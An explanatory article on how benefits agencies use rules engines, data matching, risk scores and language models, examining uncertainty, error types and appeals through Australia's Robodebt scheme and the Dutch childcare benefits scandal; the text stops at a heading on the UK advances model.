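# How AI systems in welfare and benefits decisions should expose uncertainty and support appeals

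## How benefits decisions are made and where models enter

Governments pay benefits to people who are out of work, retired, ill, disabled or short of money. For each payment, an agency has to decide who qualifies and how much they get. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24.3 million people (DWP, *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, 2026). Services Australia, which delivers that country's welfare payments, handled 468.5 million claims of all kinds in 2023-24 (Services Australia, *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27*, 2025). Agencies have long used computers to store records and calculate amounts. More recently they have added machine learning models, which estimate something about a new case from patterns in old ones, and language models, which read and write text.

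Claimants (anyone who applies for, receives or is asked to repay a benefit) usually cannot see which of these systems were used in their case. This hardly matters while payments arrive, but when they stop, claimants have to work out what the agency believed, how sure it was and what evidence it had. They can do so only if someone recorded that information and passed it on.

### From application to appeal

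Two American programs illustrate how a benefits case usually proceeds. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. States run both under federal rules.

An unemployment claim begins when the worker tells the state agency how and why the job ended. An adjudicator, the caseworker who decides these claims, then checks whether the worker earned enough in the qualifying period and was at fault for losing the job. The employer can also respond, and may say that the worker quit without good reason. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator has to question one side or both, which can take weeks. A smooth claim takes two to three weeks from filing to first payment, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Either side can appeal the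 decision to an administrative law judge.

SNAP requires more of the applicant. The household gathers payslips, a lease and other papers, and a caseworker must interview every applicant and verify income and residence. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with ten people whom SNAP had refused at least once, describes the decision letters as full of bureaucratic language and calculations. After an award, recipients must report changes, such as a rise in income or a new partner in the home, and must prove their eligibility again at intervals of six months to two years or more. Failing to do either can end the benefit or even lead to fraud charges.

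In between, the agency runs its own checks. If a check suggests that the household received too much, the agency calculates the overpayment and starts to recover it, often by withholding part of later benefits. An adverse decision is one that refuses, cuts, stops or reclaims a benefit, or imposes a penalty. It should come with a notice that gives the reasons and explains how to challenge it.

People make many mistakes in this process even when no model is involved. The US Department of Labor audits a sample of each state's unemployment decisions every quarter and scores them on fact-finding, application of the law and written reasoning. A state performs acceptably if 75% of its decisions pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states reached that level only 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019. The pandemic then cut the share of first payments that arrived within three weeks from roughly 90%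 to nearly 50%. Backlogs like that are a large part of why agencies want automation, which should be judged against the performance of overworked staff.

### Four kinds of system

Officials and vendors apply the terms "AI" and "automation" to very different systems, so it is more useful to sort the systems by their output than by label.

| System | How it works | Output | An invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
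| Rules engine | Applies eligibility rules, written as code, to the facts on file | An entitlement | "$180 a month" |
| Data matching | Compares records that different bodies hold about the same person | A discrepancy | "Payroll data show a job missing from the application" |
| Risk score | Estimates the chance of error or fraud from past cases | A ranking | "0.30, in the top tenth of claims" |
| Language model | Generates text from a question or a set of documents | An answer, summary or draft | A paragraph on how to count irregular pay |

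Rules engines are the oldest of these and the most likely to complete a case without a person. In its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last updated in October 2025, Services Australia reports that it automates some repetitive tasks in payments and does not use AI to process claims. It also promises that a human makes the final decision wherever AI assists. It makes no such promise for automation without AI, so some automated payments may go out without a person's approval. Under Connecticut DSS's *Claims Establishment* procedures, the state's eligibility system automatically starts recovering an old SNAP overpayment if the person who owes it returns to the program within 36 months.

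The newer tools can also help write rules for the older ones. StateScoop reported in May 2026 on findings that AI can speed up translating policy into code for eligibility systems, an approach known as "rules as code". If a model misread a policy and the error went into the code, the rules engine would repeat it in every case that met the rule's condition.

The US Code of Federal Regulations, at *7 C.F.R. § 272.16*, requires states to compare adult SNAP household members with a national directory of newly hired workers at application and at recertification. Before making an adverse decision based on a match, the state agency must verify the match independently, tell the household and give it a chance to respond. The federal rules in force in August 2026, as published by eCFR, set similar conditions for notices that follow other computer matches, including those from the National Accuracy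 Clearinghouse, which looks for people who receive SNAP in two states at once.

The best-documented example of a risk score in daily use is the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and an advance supports new claimants until their first regular payment. The model estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent, according to a record DWP published in December 2025. If the model rates a request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews the file and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score, and does not know whether the model flagged the request because DWP mixes high-risk requests with a control group to limit bias. Claimants can appeal against the decision in the ordinary way.

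DWP describes this as a process without automated decision-making. That is true of refusals, since only a person can decline a request that the model has flagged. But according to the same record, flagged requests take a median of one day longer than requests that go through automatically. Some claimants are therefore paid with no person involved, and the human decision protects those the model flags. DWP also reports that the model is around three times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. Even so, most flagged people could be innocent. If 4 in 100 random requests were fraudulent, about 12 in 100 flagged requests would be, and the other 88 would be honest.

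Agencies can also use scores for purposes other than detecting fraud. After October 2023, the US Department of Labor and Stanford University's RegLab began a prototype to separate simple unemployment claims from those that need more fact-finding, as Zeichner, Perez and colleagues describe. In late 2024, Services Australia tried a similar approach on a backlog of potential debts, using a model to find those likely to end in no debt, about 7% of them according to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*. Staff used the output as a prompt rather than a decision, InnovationAus reported in *Centrelink decision-making based on AI still a 'long way off'*, and officials told the Australian Senate that they were far from rolling it out.

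Agencies mostly use language models to advise staff. In May 2026, Code for America, a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic (Code for America, 2026). The partnership's first pilot, the SNAP Policy Navigator, uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer caseworkers' questions about particular cases based on federal, state and county policy. The caseworker still makes the decision. Federal rules reserve benefit determinations for civil servants whom states hire on merit, although Ho and colleagues find those rules contradictory on how much of the work software may do.

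Ohio used a language model earlier in the process, to rewrite a 470-page unemployment manual in plain language. According to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026), this cut adjudicators' research time by about 30%. Staff there also keep the final decision. Experts can check a rewritten manual once, before anyone relies on it, which is an advantage over live answers. Maryland plans to use a model later in the process. Caseworkers there process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand, and Anthropic says they will use Claude to verify documents and validate people's eligibility. Validating eligibility is very close to deciding the case. With so many documents, how carefully caseworkers check Claude's reading will probably matter more than who formally makes the decision.

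### Three kinds of doubt

Suppose a claimant named Rosa works shifts in a Connecticut café and applies for SNAP. Her last four weekly payslips are for $420, $390, $180 and $310. Connecticut instructs its caseworkers to use the last 30 days of income if that income reflects what the household can expect, and a longer period otherwise. To convert weekly pay to monthly, the caseworker multiplies the weekly average by 4.3. Rosa averaged $325 a week over the last four weeks, or $1,397.50 a month. Over the last twelve weeks, she averaged $270 a week, or $1,161 a month.

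Some of the doubt in her case is about the facts. Perhaps Rosa has lost the payslip for the $180 week. Perhaps a new-hire match has turned up a second employer that is actually the café's parent company under its legal name. These questions can be settled with more evidence, such as a payroll file or a bank statement. Australia's Robodebt scheme skipped that step and treated an average of annual income as proof of what a person had earned in a given fortnight.

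Even if Rosa hands in every payslip she has ever had, the caseworker may still doubt whether the last 30 days are representative, which is a doubt about how the rule applies. The New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules, under *Fluctuating Income*, uses a "best estimate" for workers like her that weighs past, present and expected changes in income. The New Jersey Administrative Code, at § 10:87-6.9, forbids the agency from automatically attributing past income to a household, and from using past income as a guide when changes have happened or are foreseeable. If Rosa's manager has warned her of shorter winter hours, neither average may be right. Two competent caseworkers could reach figures more than $200 apart from the same undisputed file. More documents will not help much here, but a stated reason will, because a supervisor or judge can examine it.

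The model's prediction is a separate source of doubt. Suppose a risk model gives Rosa's claim a 30% chance of containing an error. The model may be well calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 claims with that score do contain one, but the caseworker still does not know whether Rosa's claim is one of them. The estimate could also be badly off for people like Rosa, for instance if the model learned mainly from claimants on steady wages. Rosa has no document that could show this, so the agency has to check by comparing the model's past estimates with what reviewers later found.

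Language models make these doubts easy to confuse. Rosa's caseworker might ask a policy tool which period to use and get a hedged answer. The rule may leave room for judgment, in which case the caseworker should use it and write down why, or the model may have missed the right page of the manual, in which case the caseworker should open the manual. If the screen shows only "70% confident", the caseworker has to guess which it is, and Rosa has nothing specific to contest.

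### Two kinds of error

Rosa's caseworker has to pick a number anyway. If the caseworker uses $1,397.50 and Rosa's hours then fall, Rosa receives too little, but if the caseworker uses $1,161 and her hours stay steady, she receives too much. These are small examples of the two errors that any benefits system makes. Wrongful refusal denies people all or part of a benefit they have a right to, and wrongful payment gives them money they have no right to.

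A wrongful refusal immediately harms one household, often one with no savings. Millions of taxpayers share the cost of a wrongful payment, at least until the agency asks the recipient to repay it.

Governments measure wrongful payment more thoroughly. DWP estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending in the year ending March 2026, or £9.9 billion, and recovered about £1.2 billion of overpayments in the same year. It puts underpayments at 0.4%, or £1.2 billion. The underpayment figure covers only official error, meaning mistakes by the authorities. It used to include money that claimants missed through their own errors, which DWP now reports in a separate publication on unfulfilled eligibility. Within the overpayment figure, DWP defines fraud broadly, classing an overpayment as fraud if there is evidence, or merely a suspicion, of fraudulent intent.

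In the United States, SNAP has a separate error measure for refusals. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* put the national rate at 44.5% for fiscal year 2023, among cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. That rate includes late or unclear notices and procedural faults as well as wrong decisions. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, or about one in six. The overall rate was 43.81% the next year, and state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

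Ho and colleagues point out that states pay no penalty for a high rate on this measure. However, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of their SNAP benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, counting both overpayments and underpayments (USDA 2026). The payment error rate covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out families the state wrongly turned away. This gives a state that wants to protect its budget a reason to refuse doubtful cases like Rosa's. An agency that tunes a model only to reduce payment errors will build the same preference for refusal into it.

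Recovering an overpayment then shifts much of its cost to the claimant, even where the agency caused it. The *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025) requires staff to establish a claim against any household that receives too much, including through agency error, subject to minimum thresholds. North Carolina's social services department (NCDHHS) puts it more bluntly in *FNS 810 Agency Error (AE) Claims* (2017): "The issue is not who made the mistake, but rather who used the benefits." Under that policy, a household can ask for a hearing only to dispute the amount or to show that it has already paid. The federal rule on *Restoration of lost benefits* also requires states to restore benefits that a household lost through the agency's error.

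All of this assumes that the overpayment happened. If it did not, demanding repayment wrongly denies the household a benefit it has already spent. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits of fraud, and Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93%.

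## Robodebt: an average treated as proof of debt

Australia demanded money that people did not owe on a far larger scale than Michigan did. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, compared tax records with benefit records and claimed money back from people whose records did not agree. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, produced 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, reported in July 2023.

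### From tax record to debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the amount a person receives depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so claimants reported their earnings every two weeks. The Australian Taxation Office had only the totals that employers sent it, which could cover any period up to a full financial year. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how DHS turned those totals into debts:

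1. DHS divided the income in the tax data evenly across the fortnights under review.
2. It compared each averaged amount with what the claimant had reported for that fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter asking the claimant to confirm or update the income by a deadline.
4. If the claimant sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated the averages as real earnings and recalculated the benefit.
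5. It then sent a notice of the debt, with information about rights of review.
6. If the claimant did not pay, DHS could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, or go to court. It could also add a penalty.

Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. (Amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Assume the benefit has a free area of $100, the amount a claimant can earn before the benefit falls, and a taper of 50%, so each further dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

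| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings reported to DHS | None (not claiming) | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

The average is $900 above the free area, so the supposed overpayment is half of that, or $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,850, and a 10% penalty brings it to $6,435. The person actually owes nothing. If the employer had given the job's real end date, DHS would have averaged the income over the first 13 fortnights only and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

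Robodebt used data matching followed by a fixed rule, not machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that such rules behave much more predictably than systems that learn from data. Anyone at DHS could therefore have worked through an example like this one on paper before the scheme began.

DHS had matched tax and benefit records for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look into a case. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant had agreed that the result was right. The Royal Commission's overview,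 republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), reports that under Robodebt DHS treated the tax data as the main evidence of income, averaged it automatically unless the claimant produced something better, and went back several years at once. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year.

### What the tax record could not show

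The $26,000 in the example is consistent with many patterns of earnings. If the person had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it, the debt of $5,850 would be correct. With a benefit of $550 a fortnight, the true debt could be anything from nothing (if all the earnings came before the claim) to $7,150 (if the person earned at least $1,200 in every fortnight on benefit). Averaging produces one figure from that range without evidence that it is correct.

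An output that showed the uncertainty would have read something like, "Possible overpayment of $0 to $7,150. The annual total does not show when this person earned the money. Get the dates of employment or fortnightly pay records before deciding." In this case, the date the job ended would alone have reduced the debt to zero.

DHS could also have checked how often its assumption of steady earnings would be wrong. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, analysed departmental data from 2010-11 to 2018-19 in *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, or the student payment Austudy. For parenting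 payments, the share was 5 to 10%. Of the people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average. With a 50% taper, a $200 error in income can change the benefit by $100 a fortnight.

Many people also claimed for only part of a year, as in the example. About 500,000 people joined Newstart during 2015-16 and 325,000 left it.

Whiteford did this work after the scheme ended, but the government already held the earlier years of data when the scheme began. Official statistics for 2014 also showed that around 53% of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

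These figures show that the assumption was false for nearly everyone, but not how wrong the typical debt was, since some people with irregular earnings had also under-reported their income. DHS could have measured that by applying averaging to a few hundred files its officers had already reviewed and comparing the results with the debts the officers had established from pay records. Officers had picked the files most likely to contain an overpayment, so this test would probably have made averaging look better than it was.

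DHS had another warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. If the other 60% had incomes as unstable as those in Whiteford's data, at least 90% of them, or 54 of every 100 people DHS wrote to, would be assessed on the false assumption that their income was steady. In practice, DHS relied on averaging even more than the pilots suggested. By 27 January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

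### Leaving the claimant to disprove the debt

Whoever says a debt exists normally has to prove it. DHS reversed this by presuming the debt existed unless the benefit claimant could show otherwise. Carney lists this reversal among the scheme's legal faults, along with averaging and the failure to apply the correct standard of proof.

Most people would struggle to show what they earned in a particular fortnight five years ago, and DHS's website had advised claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others would not help. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission heard evidence that the agency refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

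Many people never saw the letter, because DHS wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. DHS could not infer someone's earnings from a missing reply, but the system still used the average. DHS also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

People who responded could make things worse. DHS asked them to confirm the employer's name and the total earned, and some did, because the total was correct. According to the Royal Commission's overview, nobody warned them that DHS would then spread the total over periods when they had not worked. The debt notice did not explain the calculation either. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that people therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong and found it very hard to challenge.

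### Rulings that changed one case at a time

Some claimants nevertheless appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside benefit decisions. By Murphy's count, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. Carney, then a tribunal member, made some of the 2017 rulings. The tribunal reasoned that an average, on its own, is no evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight and so cannot prove an overpayment. That reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on an average alone.

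DHS obtained other evidence in each case where the tribunal directed it to, but went on averaging everyone else's income. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, to apply that policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. If DHS thought the tribunal was wrong, it should have referred the rulings to that department, which could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier. DHS neither applied the tribunal's reasoning to other cases nor referred the rulings. The commission found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

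An appeal would also have made the cases public, whereas the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. Other claimants therefore had no easy way to learn that people with the same kind of debt had already won, and one claimant's win did not apply to the others. Even within DHS, the rulings did not reach everyone who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme.

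In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the government could not lawfully determine entitlement by averaging tax data. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Two claimants went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, DHS used other evidence to recalculate the debt to zero, hoping the case would end without a ruling. The second claimant, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for half of the financial year and then claimed Austudy while studying, much like the person in the example. DHS had averaged her income over the whole year and demanded about $2,900. In September 2019 it cut the debt to $1.48, but the case continued, according to the AI Incident Database.

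That same month, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from tax data, and on 27 November it consented to orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, Justice Davies found "no probative material" for the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The government also conceded that the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful.

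### Refunds, compensation and reform

In May 2020, the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging, and it later cancelled the unpaid debts. Murphy puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that from about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. Carney's figure of 526,000 people is higher, probably because it includes people whose debts DHS calculated from payslips or bank statements. Some of those debts were valid.

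Murphy also approved a settlement of $112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two members of the class action sought to appeal. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved an additional settlement of up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

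Most people who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further loss. People who lost no money to a false debt can take $1,000 if they show that it harmed them in some other way. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric injury. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. The fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, according to an October 2026 update to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

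Including this settlement, Carney puts the total of refunds, cancelled debts and compensation at $2.4 billion. In 2015, the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Debts based on incorrect data went out without review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear route to review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a body with power to audit these systems, and publication of first-tier tribunal decisions that raise significant points of law. The government accepted the recommendations on automation, but the Australian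 Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed that work, including a proposed legal framework, as ongoing.

### Would admitting doubt have stopped it?

Some scholars see Robodebt as a failure of law and politics rather than technology. Carney cites a 2025 article by Paul Henman that argues it was "not a techno-failure". If so, showing uncertainty would have made little difference, because the people in charge already had good reason to doubt the debts.

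Strong evidence supports this view. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

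In *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Commission did not refer either person to prosecutors because it had too little evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

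It is less clear how many others knew the scheme was unlawful. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Beach, who had the commission's findings, thought the case for deliberate or reckless abuse of office was stronger, especially from 2017 onwards. That claim was settled, so no court has tried it.

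Officials who were prepared to hide legal advice could have hidden an error rate as well. They also had a financial reason to. If the system had returned "not known" whenever it lacked pay records, DHS would have had to pay staff to investigate, and the predicted savings depended on avoiding that cost. Newspapers had published many stories about wrong debts by January 2017, but DHS kept averaging for almost three more years.

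The Ombudsman also needed to know about the doubt. In April 2017 it reported that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers cited that report for years to defend the scheme. DHS could have used its own recalculations to compile figures on how often an averaged debt shrank or disappeared once payslips arrived. Those figures would have made the Ombudsman's conclusion much harder to reach.

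Claimants could have used the information too. A notice might have read: "We do not know what you earned in each fortnight. We divided your income for the year by 26." Those two sentences would have given Amato the core of her legal argument from the start. According to the Royal Commission's overview, it was virtually impossible to work out from DHS's documents what had happened, and people needed to understand that before they could appeal. More tribunal appeals might have changed little, given how DHS treated the first 29, but better-informed claimants and their lawyers could have brought a test case to the Federal Court well before 2019.

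A warning would still have been weaker than a rule that no debt could exist without evidence of fortnightly earnings. DHS's letters gave people a limited warning that it would use the tax data if they did not reply and that this might result in a debt, but this only passed the doubt on to the claimant. The Social Security Act already required actual fortnightly income, yet DHS kept using averages until it was taken to court.

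## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the use of risk scores

Officials did not check most Robodebt debts before they went out. In the Netherlands, the benefits agency's risk model selected applications for caseworkers to review but could not refuse or stop a payment. The authorities still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

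The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and parents pay the rest. The agency now called Dienst Toeslagen awards the benefit and recovers overpayments. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on the agency in July 2020, it was a branch of the tax authority, and about 583,000 households received the benefit.

### How the model selected applications

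From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran its "risk classification model" every month, just before paying childcare and rent benefits. The model used weighted indicators to give each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score. Caseworkers then checked the highest-scoring applications against the legal requirements. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) later examined the consequences.

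One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and also unnecessary because less intrusive options existed. It fined the tax authority in December 2021. Another indicator was how long the applicant had had a citizen service number, which people who immigrate as adults receive later in life than people born in the country. An official analysis in 2022 found that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect. Deleting the citizenship field would therefore have left some of the same information in the model.

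In February 2024, a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported more basic faults in the model. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the inquiry concluded that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and that nobody had corrected it for bias. The agency had built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, but it confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud when it used the model.

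According to Amnesty International, caseworkers could not see what information had produced a risk score. If the model had shown that a family's reported childcare hours looked too high, for example, a caseworker could have checked the hours and closed the case. Without a reason, the caseworker knew only that something might be wrong, and no single document could prove that nothing was.

The agency abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Five months earlier, a court had ruled against SyRI, another Dutch system for profiling benefit claimants.

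### What happened to a selected family

A family applying for the first time had to wait for its money until the review was over, while a family that had reported a change kept receiving the old amount. The caseworker usually wrote to ask for documents. If the family did not send everything, the law required the agency to send a reminder with a new deadline, and the agency could stop the benefit only after that deadline.

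In practice the agency often skipped the reminder. Dienst Toeslagen sampled 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and caseworkers had then stopped. Caseworkers had sent a request for information in 92 of them and received no complete reply in 88. They had sent a reminder in only six of those 88. Some teams also stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder. Like Robodebt, the process treated a missing reply as enough to decide the case. Amnesty found that parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

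The sums were large because the agency could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parents' own share. Suppose childcare costs a family €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 80% of that, or €12,000. The parents should pay the other €3,000 but pay only €2,500. If the benefit is recalculated on the €14,500 the nursery received, they are entitled to €11,600 and should repay €400. The agency would demand all €12,000, immediately and in one payment.

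The agency had a label for "intent or gross negligence", which could disqualify people from a personal payment plan. For some periods it applied the label automatically to any debt above a certain amount. An unpaid €500 could lead to a €12,000 debt, and the agency could then treat the size of that debt as proof of bad faith. Of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected, 3,085, or about 12%, ended with this label.

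Caseworkers could also mark a family for special treatment, which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did so in 233 of the 600 childcare files that Dienst Toeslagen sampled from those the model had selected.

*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes how a mother named Leysner received a bill for more than €100,000 while she was a student with three children under six. Sorting it out took nine years, during which she suffered from depression and separated from the children's father.

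### The model's part in the scandal

The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 of them for rent benefit. They came from just over 80,000 people, of whom the authorities have recognised about 5,500 as victims of the childcare scandal. The scandal had tens of thousands of victims overall, so most must have got into trouble in some other way. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

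Dienst Toeslagen tested whether applicants selected by the model fared worse than others. It compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that the agency had picked for review because the family received a large benefit. Each group included 100 applicants chosen because they were known victims. Among the remaining 500 in each group, 146 in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group turned out to be recognised victims. Caseworkers put the special-treatment mark on the model's cases more often (233 against 186), but otherwise treated the two groups similarly. The agency concluded that it had no evidence of harsher treatment after selection by the model.

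Two outside professors validated that study, but agency staff read the files, and they did not judge whether any decision was right. Equal treatment after selection also does not make the selection fair. If a model sends a disproportionate number of non-citizens into a process that ruins families, it harms them even when the process ruins everyone else in it at the same rate.

Officials singled out groups without using a model. They investigated childminding agencies and nurseries they suspected of fraud, and treated the parents who used them as suspects too. Nextens, a Dutch tax news site, describes two complaints that prompted the data protection authority's investigation. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that officials were keeping parents' second nationalities in an Excel file. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin,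 lost their benefit.

The tax authority also had a financial motive. According to Amnesty, the authority had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which rewarded large repayment claims whether or not they were correct.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, could have ended the practice of reclaiming everything but upheld it for years. It accepted the agency's view that the law did not allow a smaller correction, and abandoned that position only in October 2019. Until then, a parent could prove on appeal that the error was trivial and still lose. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of a first parliamentary inquiry, criticised the courts as well as the government and parliament.

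Compensation began in 2020, and the cabinet later promised victims a fixed payment of €30,000. Amnesty International objected that this ignored individual losses and offered no redress for discrimination by the model. Parents harmed after the model selected them can claim as victims of the wider scandal. In December 2024, the government had still not decided whether the selection itself deserves compensation. It was also following the payments planned for students whom the grants agency DUO had treated unfairly.

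Dienst Toeslagen says it cannot check every application by hand and still needs some form of risk selection. By late 2024 it was piloting a new model for rent benefit. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### What a flag is worth

Caseworkers cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications the Dutch model selected. This figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because it counts caseworkers' decisions rather than applications with serious errors, and it includes families who failed to answer a letter. In the sample of 600 childcare cases, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. The 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

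Suppose instead that an agency knew the truth about every case. Of its 100,000 claimants, 2% have a serious error in their claim. Its model flags 70% of those claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 93,100 | 93,700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,400 of the 6,300 flagged claims, or 22%, contain an error. The model wrongly flags one correct claim in 20, but correct claims are so common that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than three to one. Statisticians call the 2% the base rate, and the value of a flag depends heavily on it. With the same model, about 7% of flagged claims would contain an error if the base rate were 0.5%, and 61% would if it were 10%.

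The model is still useful for choosing which claims to review, because a caseworker who opens flagged files will find errors 11 times as often as one who opens files at random. However, a flag is a very poor reason to stop a claim.

Human review reduces the number of innocent people who suffer, but some still do. If caseworkers find all 1,400 real errors but also wrongly find errors in 10% of the 4,900 correct claims, 490 of their 1,890 findings, or about a quarter, will be wrong.

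A score also adds no new facts about the family, because the model calculates it from information the agency already holds. A caseworker who finds a file slightly odd and then treats a high score as confirmation may be counting the same oddity twice. Unlike a bank statement or a nursery's invoice, which can show that a claim is wrong, a score can only show that the claim resembles others that caseworkers once marked as wrong. In the Dutch case, many of those marks may have meant only that a letter went unanswered.

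### The UK's model for advances

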